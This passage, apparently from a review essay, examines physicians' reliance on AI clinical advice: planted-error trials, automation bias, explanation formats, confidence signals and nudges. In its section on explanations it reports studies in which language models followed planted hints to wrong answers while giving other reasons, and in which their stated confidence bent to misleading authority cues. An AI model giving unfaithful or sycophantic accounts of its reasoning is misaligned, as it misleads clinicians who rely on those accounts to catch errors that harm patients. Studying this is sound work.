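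The objection is a good one, because the trial measured a drop in scores and inferred automation bias from it. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap between the groups as stronger automation bias. But a physician who checked the recommendation carefully and found it convincing would lose the same points as one who copied it without thinking, and only the second fits the definition of automation bias. The randomised comparison does show that wrong advice caused the lower scores, and the reply doesn't dispute that.

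To decide between the two readings, researchers would have to give physicians identical advice under different labels. Half of the advice would appear to come from an AI and half from a human specialist, and some of each would be wrong. The part of the effect that is specific to machines is then

(accuracy with right AI advice − accuracy with wrong AI advice) − (accuracy with right human advice − accuracy with wrong human advice)

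Suppose physicians are 85% accurate with right advice under either label. If wrong advice lowers this to 60% under both labels, the result is 25 − 25 = 0, so the AI label made no difference. If wrong advice lowers it to 50% under the AI label and 60% under the other, the result is 35 − 25 = 10 points. The researchers should also record whether physicians check the advice, and include a group that gets no advice. The trial has to be large, because estimating a difference between two differences takes about four times as many participants as estimating a simple difference with the same precision.

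*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* (Gaube, Suresh, Raue and colleagues, 2021) showed chest X-rays to radiologists and to physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, each with a piece of diagnostic advice. The study varied whether the advice was correct and whether it was attributed to an AI or a radiologist, although human experts wrote all of it.

Wrong advice made physicians significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it seemed to come from an AI, but their scepticism did not protect them from its errors. This supports Zwaan and colleagues, at least on the effect of the label. The experiment can't rule out that a language model misleads people in other ways, such as by giving a fluent explanation for every wrong answer.

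A randomised study from October 2026 also varied the apparent source of advice. Internal medicine faculty rated AI consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human (*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, 2026). This is evidence against a general tendency to defer to machines, but it doesn't settle the dispute about errors, which requires comparing adoption rates for wrong advice alone. Physicians could adopt 80% of the advice under both labels and still reject more of the wrong advice when it was labelled as human.

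Doctors and models can also make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that suggests diagnoses while the doctor is still talking to the patient. When physicians could see the suggestions, 56.9% of their errors matched a wrong suggestion from the AI, compared with 40.4% when the suggestions were hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. The simple four-cell count would therefore overstate how many errors the AI caused, because doctors would have made many of them anyway.

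If doctors defer to machines in particular, it might help to warn them about AI or change how the advice looks. If they are simply reasoning from bad information, warnings will do less, and hospitals should put more effort into making the model accurate and giving doctors an independent source to check. Even then, a model's errors would deserve special attention, because one model can give the same wrong advice in thousands of consultations.

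### When outcomes contradict the AI

A doctor who can't spot an AI's mistake at first might learn to from what happens to her patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

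The patients' classification had no bearing on how well the treatment worked. In the first experiment, the treatment raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70% in both groups. In the second, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1: "high" | Experiment 1: "low" | Experiment 2: "high" | Experiment 2: "low" |
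|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians treated more of the patients whom the AI had called highly sensitive, and thought that the treatment worked better for them. More troublingly, physicians in the second experiment rated a useless treatment for "highly sensitive" patients almost as highly as others had rated one that raised recovery by 50 percentage points. Both ratings are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Physicians may have been judging the treatment by how many treated patients recovered, without considering how many would have recovered anyway.

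Physicians also saw less evidence against the AI's advice because they followed it. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happens without treatment. The same problem would arise in real care if doctors gave a drug to nearly everyone a model recommended it for.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since physicians knew nothing about the disease and were likely to assume that somebody had validated the system. The small patient groups partly support this view. The average physician in the first experiment treated about 27 "high" and 17 "low" patients, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points or more between the two groups' recovery rates. A physician who expected the classification to be right had only modest evidence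 that it was wrong. Deference is harder to defend in the second experiment, where physicians read that the treatment's effectiveness was unproven, and the average physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at the same rate.

The experiments don't show that the AI label caused the problem, because no physicians received the same classification from a human. Members of the public behaved in much the same way in an earlier version that did not present the classification as AI-based. That fits the explanation Zwaan and colleagues prefer, but the earlier version differed in its participants as well as its label.

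In the first experiment, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but their trust in it again did not predict how strongly its classification affected whom they treated.

### How much experience protects

Two breast imaging experiments planted errors and compared clinicians at different career stages. In the newer one, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read 15 invented imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and chose what to do next. Each report had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one version of each report.

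| Study | Experience | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Least experienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
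| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.4 |

Experience helped in both studies, but advanced residents in the second resisted wrong advice far better than very experienced radiologists in the first. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. The residents read reports that already described the findings, so anyone who knew what those findings implied could see that the AI's estimate didn't fit. The radiologists had to interpret the images themselves, and a suggested category may have affected what they thought they saw.

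The early-stage residents did worst on cancers. In malignant cases, they chose the right next step 23 times out of 25 (92%) with a sensible estimate and 12 times out of 25 (48%) with a misleading one. The small numbers make these percentages imprecise, but the fall is too large to dismiss. Advanced residents' median confidence in the AI fell from 5 out of 5 for sensible estimates to 1 for misleading ones, while early-stage residents' fell only from 4 to 3. In Lee and See's terms, the advanced residents' trust had much better resolution.

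Senior clinicians who are more willing to override AI are not necessarily better at choosing when to do it. In the study of ear images, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 14 of 30 for senior residents and 8 of 48 for junior residents. The numbers are small, but they don't show professors' overrides to be more accurate than senior residents'. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 made little difference to either residents or fully trained physicians.

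Seniority helps only where a doctor has relevant experience, and physicians often ask OpenEvidence about fields other than their own. A cardiologist with 20 years of practice who asks about a skin rash may be no better than a junior resident at spotting a wrong answer.

Relying on AI might erode the skill doctors need to catch its mistakes. Sánchez cites a study that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using AI routinely. The share that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though something else that changed over the same period could explain the drop.

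### Written cases and artificial error rates

Trials that plant errors use much higher error rates than a hospital would tolerate. Half of the estimates in the residents' study were misleading, as were three of the six recommendations given to the physicians in Pakistan who received flawed advice. By contrast, the panel in the Kenyan trial rated 4.2% of red alerts as unsafe.

The scores from Pakistan give a rough idea of why this matters. If physicians score 84.9% with sound advice and 61.7% with flawed advice, and a share *e* of the advice is flawed, their average is

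84.9 − 23.2*e*

This gives the 73.3% in the trial when half of the advice is flawed, and 83.7% when 5% is. If the same physicians scored 75% without AI, they would score higher with it as long as less than about 43% of the advice was flawed.

However, the formula holds only if doctors catch the same share of errors however rare those errors are. They probably catch fewer after seeing the model be right 50 times in a row. If their score on flawed cases dropped to 30%, the average would become 84.9 − 54.9*e*, and the break-even point would fall to about 18%. At an error rate of 5%, the average would still be 82.2%, so doctors would do better with the AI overall, but the few patients whose doctors received wrong advice would fare much worse, and the average doesn't reflect how serious those cases are.

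Breast screening shows that AI can help overall even though its wrong suggestions mislead mammogram readers. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 with standard reading, without wrongly flagging a larger share of healthy women. The trial tested a specialised imaging system in an organised programme, so the result doesn't carry over to a chatbot that advises on treatment. But it shows why the results of planted-error trials can't be treated as the net effect of using AI.

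Tests that use written cases can underestimate or overestimate how well doctors spot wrong advice in practice. A doctor reading a written case can't examine the patient again, phone a colleague or wait to see whether a fever falls, any of which might expose a wrong recommendation. But she also knows she is in a study, has several minutes for each case and can find all the relevant facts on one page. At the end of a long clinic, she has fewer chances to notice that the advice is wrong.

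There is little direct evidence from live care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that checked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence against direct copying. The results suggest that physicians did not copy wholesale, but comparing whole groups of notes could easily miss a doctor who accepts one wrong suggestion in 50.

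Researchers can't ethically plant dangerous advice in the care of real patients, so they have to wait for the model to make mistakes. If 4% of advice is unsafe, experts must review about 2,500 pieces of advice to find 100 unsafe ones. Even the Kenyan panel's review of 1,000 alerts was too small to show whether clinicians usually reject unsafe advice.

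## Explanations and visible reasoning

Clinicians might catch more wrong advice if the model gave its reasons. If a tool recommends waiting before treating a two-year-old's ear infection, for example, the doctor could read its reasons and notice a bad one. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

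The argument has four premises:

1. The explanation reflects how the model reached its output.
2. The clinician can check the explanation.
3. Checking it exposes errors in the advice.
4. The clinician then acts on what she has found.

An explanation can fail on any of these and still make her more confident in the advice.

### Whether the explanation reflects how the answer arose

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Reading the explanation can't establish this because, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, a model's stated reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer. Researchers therefore have to change something and see whether the answer changes too.

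In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the reasoning they stated for 100 exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each with a quote from the question. The researchers then blanked out the evidence for one step at a time, and only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This is limited evidence of unfaithfulness, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A model could rely on all of them and still give the same answer when one is missing.

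Their test with hints is more convincing. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Accuracy fell by at least 65 percentage points, so the hint had clearly changed most of these answers, but the explanations usually gave other reasons. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. An explanation could hide content steering in the same way, by giving several clinical reasons for amoxicillin without mentioning that the doctor had suggested it.

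In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in exam questions and examined the models' chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out. In one question, they replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic". Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across the 11 open models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning.

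That figure probably overstates the problem, because a sound explanation can leave out a detail that doesn't matter. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5%. The 11 models were also small. But accuracy hardly changed when the written reasoning was corrupted or left out, which suggests that these models were not using it much. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that correct clinical answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. This may be because a model that already has the answer doesn't need the reasoning much.

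A doctor needs a faithful explanation to learn whether her own remark or the patient's sex influenced the model, but even an unfaithful one can help her check whether the advice is right. If the tool recommends waiting because there is no discharge from the child's ear, she can look in the ear, whether or not that fact affected the model's recommendation.

### When the explanation reveals the fault

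In an older trial, the explanations did point to what was wrong with the model, but clinicians still followed its advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They saw two cases without AI and six with an image model's ratings. In three of those six, the ratings came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

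Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. For the model biased by age, the heatmap highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density. For one biased to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, it highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI, in points (95% confidence interval) |
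|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (−2.7 to 7.2). At the upper end of that range, heatmaps would have recovered nearly two-thirds of the lost accuracy, leaving more than a third unrecovered.

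The explanations most likely failed because clinicians could not readily check them. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model's output, but not which feature there mattered or why. A clinician who saw coloured vertebrae had to work out that bone density indicates age, and that the model was using age instead of signs of pneumonia. The accuracy figures can't show whether clinicians missed this or noticed it and followed the advice anyway.

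Heatmaps also added little in a study described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* When 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and only to 88.5% when they also saw a map of what had influenced it. Some studies of explanations have more favourable results because of their design. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the advice was correct, so an explanation that only persuaded people to follow it would have raised their accuracy as much as one that helped them judge it.

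### Three formats in radiology

Language models give explanations in words, which a clinician can check against the patient more easily than a coloured patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The plain answer gave one diagnosis with little or no justification. The differential diagnosis listed five possibilities in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The third format gave one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

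Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, using a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from options. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. In the table, "accepted" means the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's diagnosis, or the first one on its list.

| | Plain answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
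|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (24 more had no AI) | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on list), 80% (anywhere on list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Accepted right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Accepted right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
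| Accepted wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Accepted wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, 7.2 points above the plain answer and 9.7 above the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors. The bottom row supports this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with a plain answer that explained almost nothing (30.6%).

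Some of the advantage over the plain answer may come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its number of correct answers from 15 to 16 out of 20, which could add up to five percentage points to clinicians' accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it had no significant advantage on the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the plain answer, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. These percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, which is too few to show whether better advice explains the advantage.

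Length doesn't explain the gap between 80% and 30%, since the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step explanations 189. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering anything that isn't on it. Step-by-step reasoning follows one line of argument, and a radiologist who sees that a step contradicts the scan can consider other diagnoses. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, the right one was second.

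The formats also produced different mistakes. The plain answer was wrong in five cases, the list's first diagnosis in seven, and the step-by-step answer in four. The acceptance rates therefore come from different sets of errors, and some errors are easier to believe than others. Radiologists also didn't give a diagnosis before seeing the model's, so some who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake without the model. The list may well encourage overreliance, but the true difference could be much smaller than 50 points.

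The results for correct diagnoses also cast doubt on how closely radiologists checked the reasoning. They accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the step-by-step explanation was wrong and 90.8% when it was right. If they had judged the diagnosis by its explanation, a wrong explanation should have made them less likely to accept it. They may have compared the diagnosis directly with the image, which is sensible but would make the explanation less important than the study's conclusion implies. Radiologists also found the three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital could not have learned which one worked best by asking its staff which they liked.

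Checking a model's reasoning could also lead a careful physician to reject a correct answer because it is badly explained. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a rare neurological condition that most of the participating physicians missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and didn't support the diagnosis with evidence.

### Watching the model use tools

An agentic model can search the literature, run a clinical calculator or examine part of an image without a user directing each step. If the screen shows these actions, a clinician can see some of what the model did as well as its written account of its reasoning. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 using such tools with o3 without them and with the older GPT-4o. Three US physicians reviewed 315 difficult cases that required interpreting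 images.

The physicians preferred the tool-using version's reasoning in 265 cases (84.1%), and in 89.6% of the treatment cases. In their notes, they most often credited it for citing literature and guidelines (119 cases), then for pointing to the relevant part of an image (69) and for correcting itself (66). When they rejected its reasoning, their most common complaint was that it repeated itself without making progress.

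The tool-using model answered only 110 of 315 cases correctly (34.9%). Physicians preferred 265 of its explanations, and at least 155 of those led to a wrong answer, even if the physicians preferred its reasoning in all 110 correct cases. Visible searches and tool use therefore increased trust in the reasoning without showing that the conclusion was right.

The study provides much less evidence about decisions. The physicians ranked the three models' answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, but did not diagnose or treat anyone, with or without AI. Yan and colleagues count ranking a wrong answer first as over-reliance. Physicians did this with 23.9% of the tool-using model's wrong answers and 27.4% of those from the version without tools. But one answer had to come first even when all three were wrong, so a physician could rank a wrong answer first and still refuse to act on it.

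The physicians ranked the tool-using model first in 105 of the 110 cases it got right and 49 of the 205 it got wrong, so they could often tell when its answer was the best of the three. The version without tools was right in only about 22% of cases, so some of the preference for the tool-using model may come from its better answers rather than from seeing the tools.

The low accuracy is weak evidence about current models, because the researchers collected o3's answers in June 2025. They chose o3 over GPT-5 because newer models no longer showed users the details of their tool use. If that continues, clinicians will lose this way of checking, however well it works.

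### A tool that clinicians could probe

Clinicians may learn more by examining the model's evidence themselves than by reading a finished explanation. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called AICare with 16 clinicians and trainees in three Chinese hospital departments. In nephrology, AICare predicts whether a dialysis patient will die within a year, and in obstetrics, whether a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth prematurely.

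The screen shows how the predicted risk changed from visit to visit and which facts about the patient influenced it most. Clinicians can point to a visit to see its values, click on a test result to lay its history over the risk curve, or compare the patient with others. A language model adds a written summary. Clinicians could not experiment with the prediction, but the researchers plan to let them alter a test result and see whether the risk changes.

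Each participant assessed five real past cases with AICare and five with an ordinary display of the same records.

| Outcome | Participants analysed | With AICare | Without | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct assessments | 8 | 72.5% | 62.5% | 0.62 |
| Seconds per case | 12 | 118 | 113 | 0.77 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 0.02 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.71 | 3.29 | 0.02 |

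The study also measured trust (5.2 out of 7) and usability (64 out of 100), recorded what participants did on the screen, and interviewed some of them. Participants clearly felt more confident and less burdened with AICare. It is unknown whether they made better decisions, since the difference in accuracy was only 29 correct assessments out of 40 against 25 out of 40. The researchers write that AICare allows clinicians to "decouple their confidence from the model's raw accuracy". They present this as a benefit, but it is also dangerous for clinicians' confidence not to depend on how accurate the model is.

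In screen recordings, senior clinicians pointed to places on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as junior ones. Zhu, Sui and colleagues interpret this as experts testing the model while juniors relied on it for structure. In nephrology, seniors' correct assessments rose from 14 to 20 out of 25 with the tool, while juniors' fell from 11 to 9 out of 15. We would expect this pattern if probing helps only people who know what to look for. But each analysis included only three juniors, neither change in accuracy was significant, and moving a cursor over a graph doesn't prove that a clinician is thinking critically.

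The researchers deliberately included incorrect predictions but don't report accuracy separately for those cases, so the results don't show whether participants caught the errors. The interviews include one clear example of a successful check. A chief physician noticed that the written summary had flagged digestive disease when the recorded value was zero. She could see the mistake because the claim was specific and the record was beside it.

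### Persuading and making checks cheaper

Some explanations mainly persuade the doctor to follow the advice, while others make it easier to check whether the advice is wrong. Suppose the tool recommends waiting because most ear infections clear up without treatment. That is true, but it would be equally true of a child who needs an antibiotic, so it makes the advice more convincing without helping the doctor check it. If the tool instead recommends waiting because there is no discharge from the ear, the doctor can confirm this in seconds, and the advice would change if there were discharge.

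An explanation that makes advice quicker to check can save a doctor a lot of time. If advice is wrong with probability *e*, and a check lasting *t* minutes exposes a share *d* of the errors, she spends an average of *t*/(*ed*) minutes checking for each error she catches. With 5% of advice wrong and a two-minute check that exposes 80% of errors, that is 50 minutes. If the explanation shows her the deciding fact and cuts the check to 15 seconds, the time per error caught falls to about six minutes. But if a persuasive explanation makes her read less critically, so that the two-minute check exposes only 40% of errors, it rises to 100 minutes.

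An explanation can also have both effects. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found this with linked sources in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only the AI was right at first.

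| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| AI wrong, physician right: gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

When physicians saw no support for a wrong answer, they nearly always kept their own (right-hand column), which lends some support to the idea that clinicians act on what they find. Checking failed when a source seemed to support the AI (left-hand column), because physicians then switched almost as readily when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Following a supported answer was reasonable on average, since the AI was right in 121 of those 144 cases, but the sources did little to help physicians recognise the 23 wrong answers.

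Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources at random, so the figures can't prove that apparent support caused the switching. Physicians already convinced by the AI's answer might have judged its sources more generously. Still, the result fits other evidence that explanations can persuade when they shouldn't. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

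Researchers can separate the two effects by showing clinicians the same right and wrong advice with and without an explanation. An explanation that raises acceptance of both equally is only persuasive, as with interface B in the earlier worked example. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review in which explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference.

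Developers can also make a model's explanations easier to check. A useful explanation would list the few facts about the patient that the advice depends on, show each beside the record it came from, and state what finding would reverse the recommendation. The doctor would still have to look in the child's ear, because no explanation can reveal a fact that neither she nor the model has. She also needs some sign of which recommendations are most likely to be wrong if she receives 50 in a day and has time to examine only five properly.

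## Reliability signals and the order of work

Developers offer reliability signals, such as a percentage or a coloured light beside each recommendation, to show a doctor which five of the day's 50 to check. They can also delay the advice until she has formed her own view.

### Calibrated confidence

A confidence score is the software's estimate of the probability that its answer is right. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) defines calibration as how closely these scores match the true likelihood of being correct. If a calibrated tool gives each of 100 recommendations a score of 80%, about 80 of them are right. If only 60 are right, the tool is overconfident.

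Suppose that 45 of the day's 50 recommendations are right. A tool that puts "90%" beside every one is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing, because it only repeats its overall accuracy. A more informative tool might divide the same recommendations like this:

| Score on the screen | Recommendations | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 45 | 5 |

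If the doctor checks five recommendations a day at random, she will find an average of one error every two days, compared with two errors a day if she picks her five from the ten with low scores. The overall accuracy of 90% can help her decide whether to use the tool, but she needs the score for the advice on this child's ear to know whether it is among the doubtful ten.

A language model's stated confidence may not provide such a score. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, when models received misleading cues that seemed to come from an authority, their average stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

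Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), tested how people respond when confidence labels mislead them. In the study, 184 adults answered 20 logic puzzles. They answered each one alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right half the time. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the label was helpful (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one) and by only 2 points where it was misleading. When the AI gave a right answer with low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer stayed wrong more often than they corrected themselves.

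Fregosi and colleagues describe this as a comparison of calibrated and miscalibrated confidence. Calibration limits how often labels mislead, but even a well-calibrated tool will produce some misleading ones. In the table above, six of the ten low-scoring recommendations are right, and a doctor who distrusts low scores may reject them. One of the 40 high-scoring recommendations is wrong, and she is unlikely to check it.

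The review by Jackson and colleagues found only two studies in which clinicians saw the AI's certainty. In one, the display improved diagnoses overall, but performance fell when the displayed certainty was high.

### A traffic light based on three models

The research group whose planted errors misled physicians in Pakistan has since tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians, all trained in using language models, six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

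A randomly chosen group also saw a nudge showing ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, plus a percentage and a traffic light for the particular recommendation. According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the benchmark accuracy is 90%, ratings of 95, 90 and 70 average 85 and turn the light red.

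Reducing a score to three colours can improve decisions, even though it discards information. In a randomised experiment with loan specialists, Hoong found that a coarse signal with a carefully chosen cut-off led to better decisions than a continuous risk score.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the score weights the six cases equally and the whole gain came from the three flawed ones, those with the nudge scored about 15 points higher on the flawed cases. In the group's earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by about 23 points per flawed case, so a 15-point gain would be substantial, though the true effect could be much smaller.

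The trial can't show which part of the nudge worked, because everyone in the treatment group saw both the traffic light and the benchmark figure. The traffic light may have directed physicians to the flawed cases, or the benchmark figure may have made them more suspicious of all the advice. General suspicion helps when half the advice is wrong, but would be much less useful with a tool that is nearly always right. The researchers would need four groups to separate the two effects: one with both parts, one with neither, and one with each part alone.

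The three raters are also less independent than they look, because one of them is the model that gives the advice. This probably mattered less in the trial than it would in practice. The researchers had inserted the errors into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 could notice a mistake it would not have made. In a clinic, it would be rating its own mistakes. The other two models may share them, for instance if all three learned a dose from a guideline that has since changed. The light would then probably be orange or green, giving the doctor more reason to trust the wrong dose than if she had seen no light.

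The light can also turn red for correct advice. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of correct ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 recommendations when half are wrong, as in the trial, and when 5% are wrong. The last row compares a doctor who discards all red-light advice with one who follows every recommendation, assuming the first doctor is right 70% of the time on her own.

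| | Half of advice wrong | 5% of advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations marked red | 400 | 40 |
| Right recommendations marked red | 100 | 190 |
| Share of red lights that mark wrong advice | 80% | 17% |
| Change in correct decisions from discarding red-light advice | +250 | −29 |

Discarding red-light advice would have been a good strategy in a trial like this one, but it would do harm with a more accurate tool. In a clinic, a red light has to prompt physicians to check the advice, and a higher average score doesn't show whether they checked it or just discarded it.

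### Accuracy on similar cases

A localised reliability signal shows the clinician how often the tool was right on past cases similar to the current one. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a paper on physicians' reliance on AI, recommends such signals based on an experiment with 272 participants. According to its abstract, stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its performance on similar cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

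For *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited US adults online to guess from census data whether people in California earned more than $80,000. The participants, who were not physicians, made 40 guesses and learned after each one whether it was correct. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

Behzad and colleagues produced the signal by training a second model, a decision tree, on the AI's mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups by characteristics such as education and working hours. The screen showed the share of each group that the AI had classified correctly, next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

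Four groups saw the AI's predictions. The last three columns give the odds that participants followed the AI, relative to participants who saw only its prediction. These odds are calculated from the study's regression results.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Odds of following: AI right | AI wrong, signal low | AI wrong, signal high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
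| Prediction alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

These results support only part of the later paper's summary. Stating the overall accuracy hardly improved scores and seems to have made people follow right and wrong advice alike. Both signals about the individual case helped, but an ordinary confidence score helped at least as much as accuracy on similar cases.

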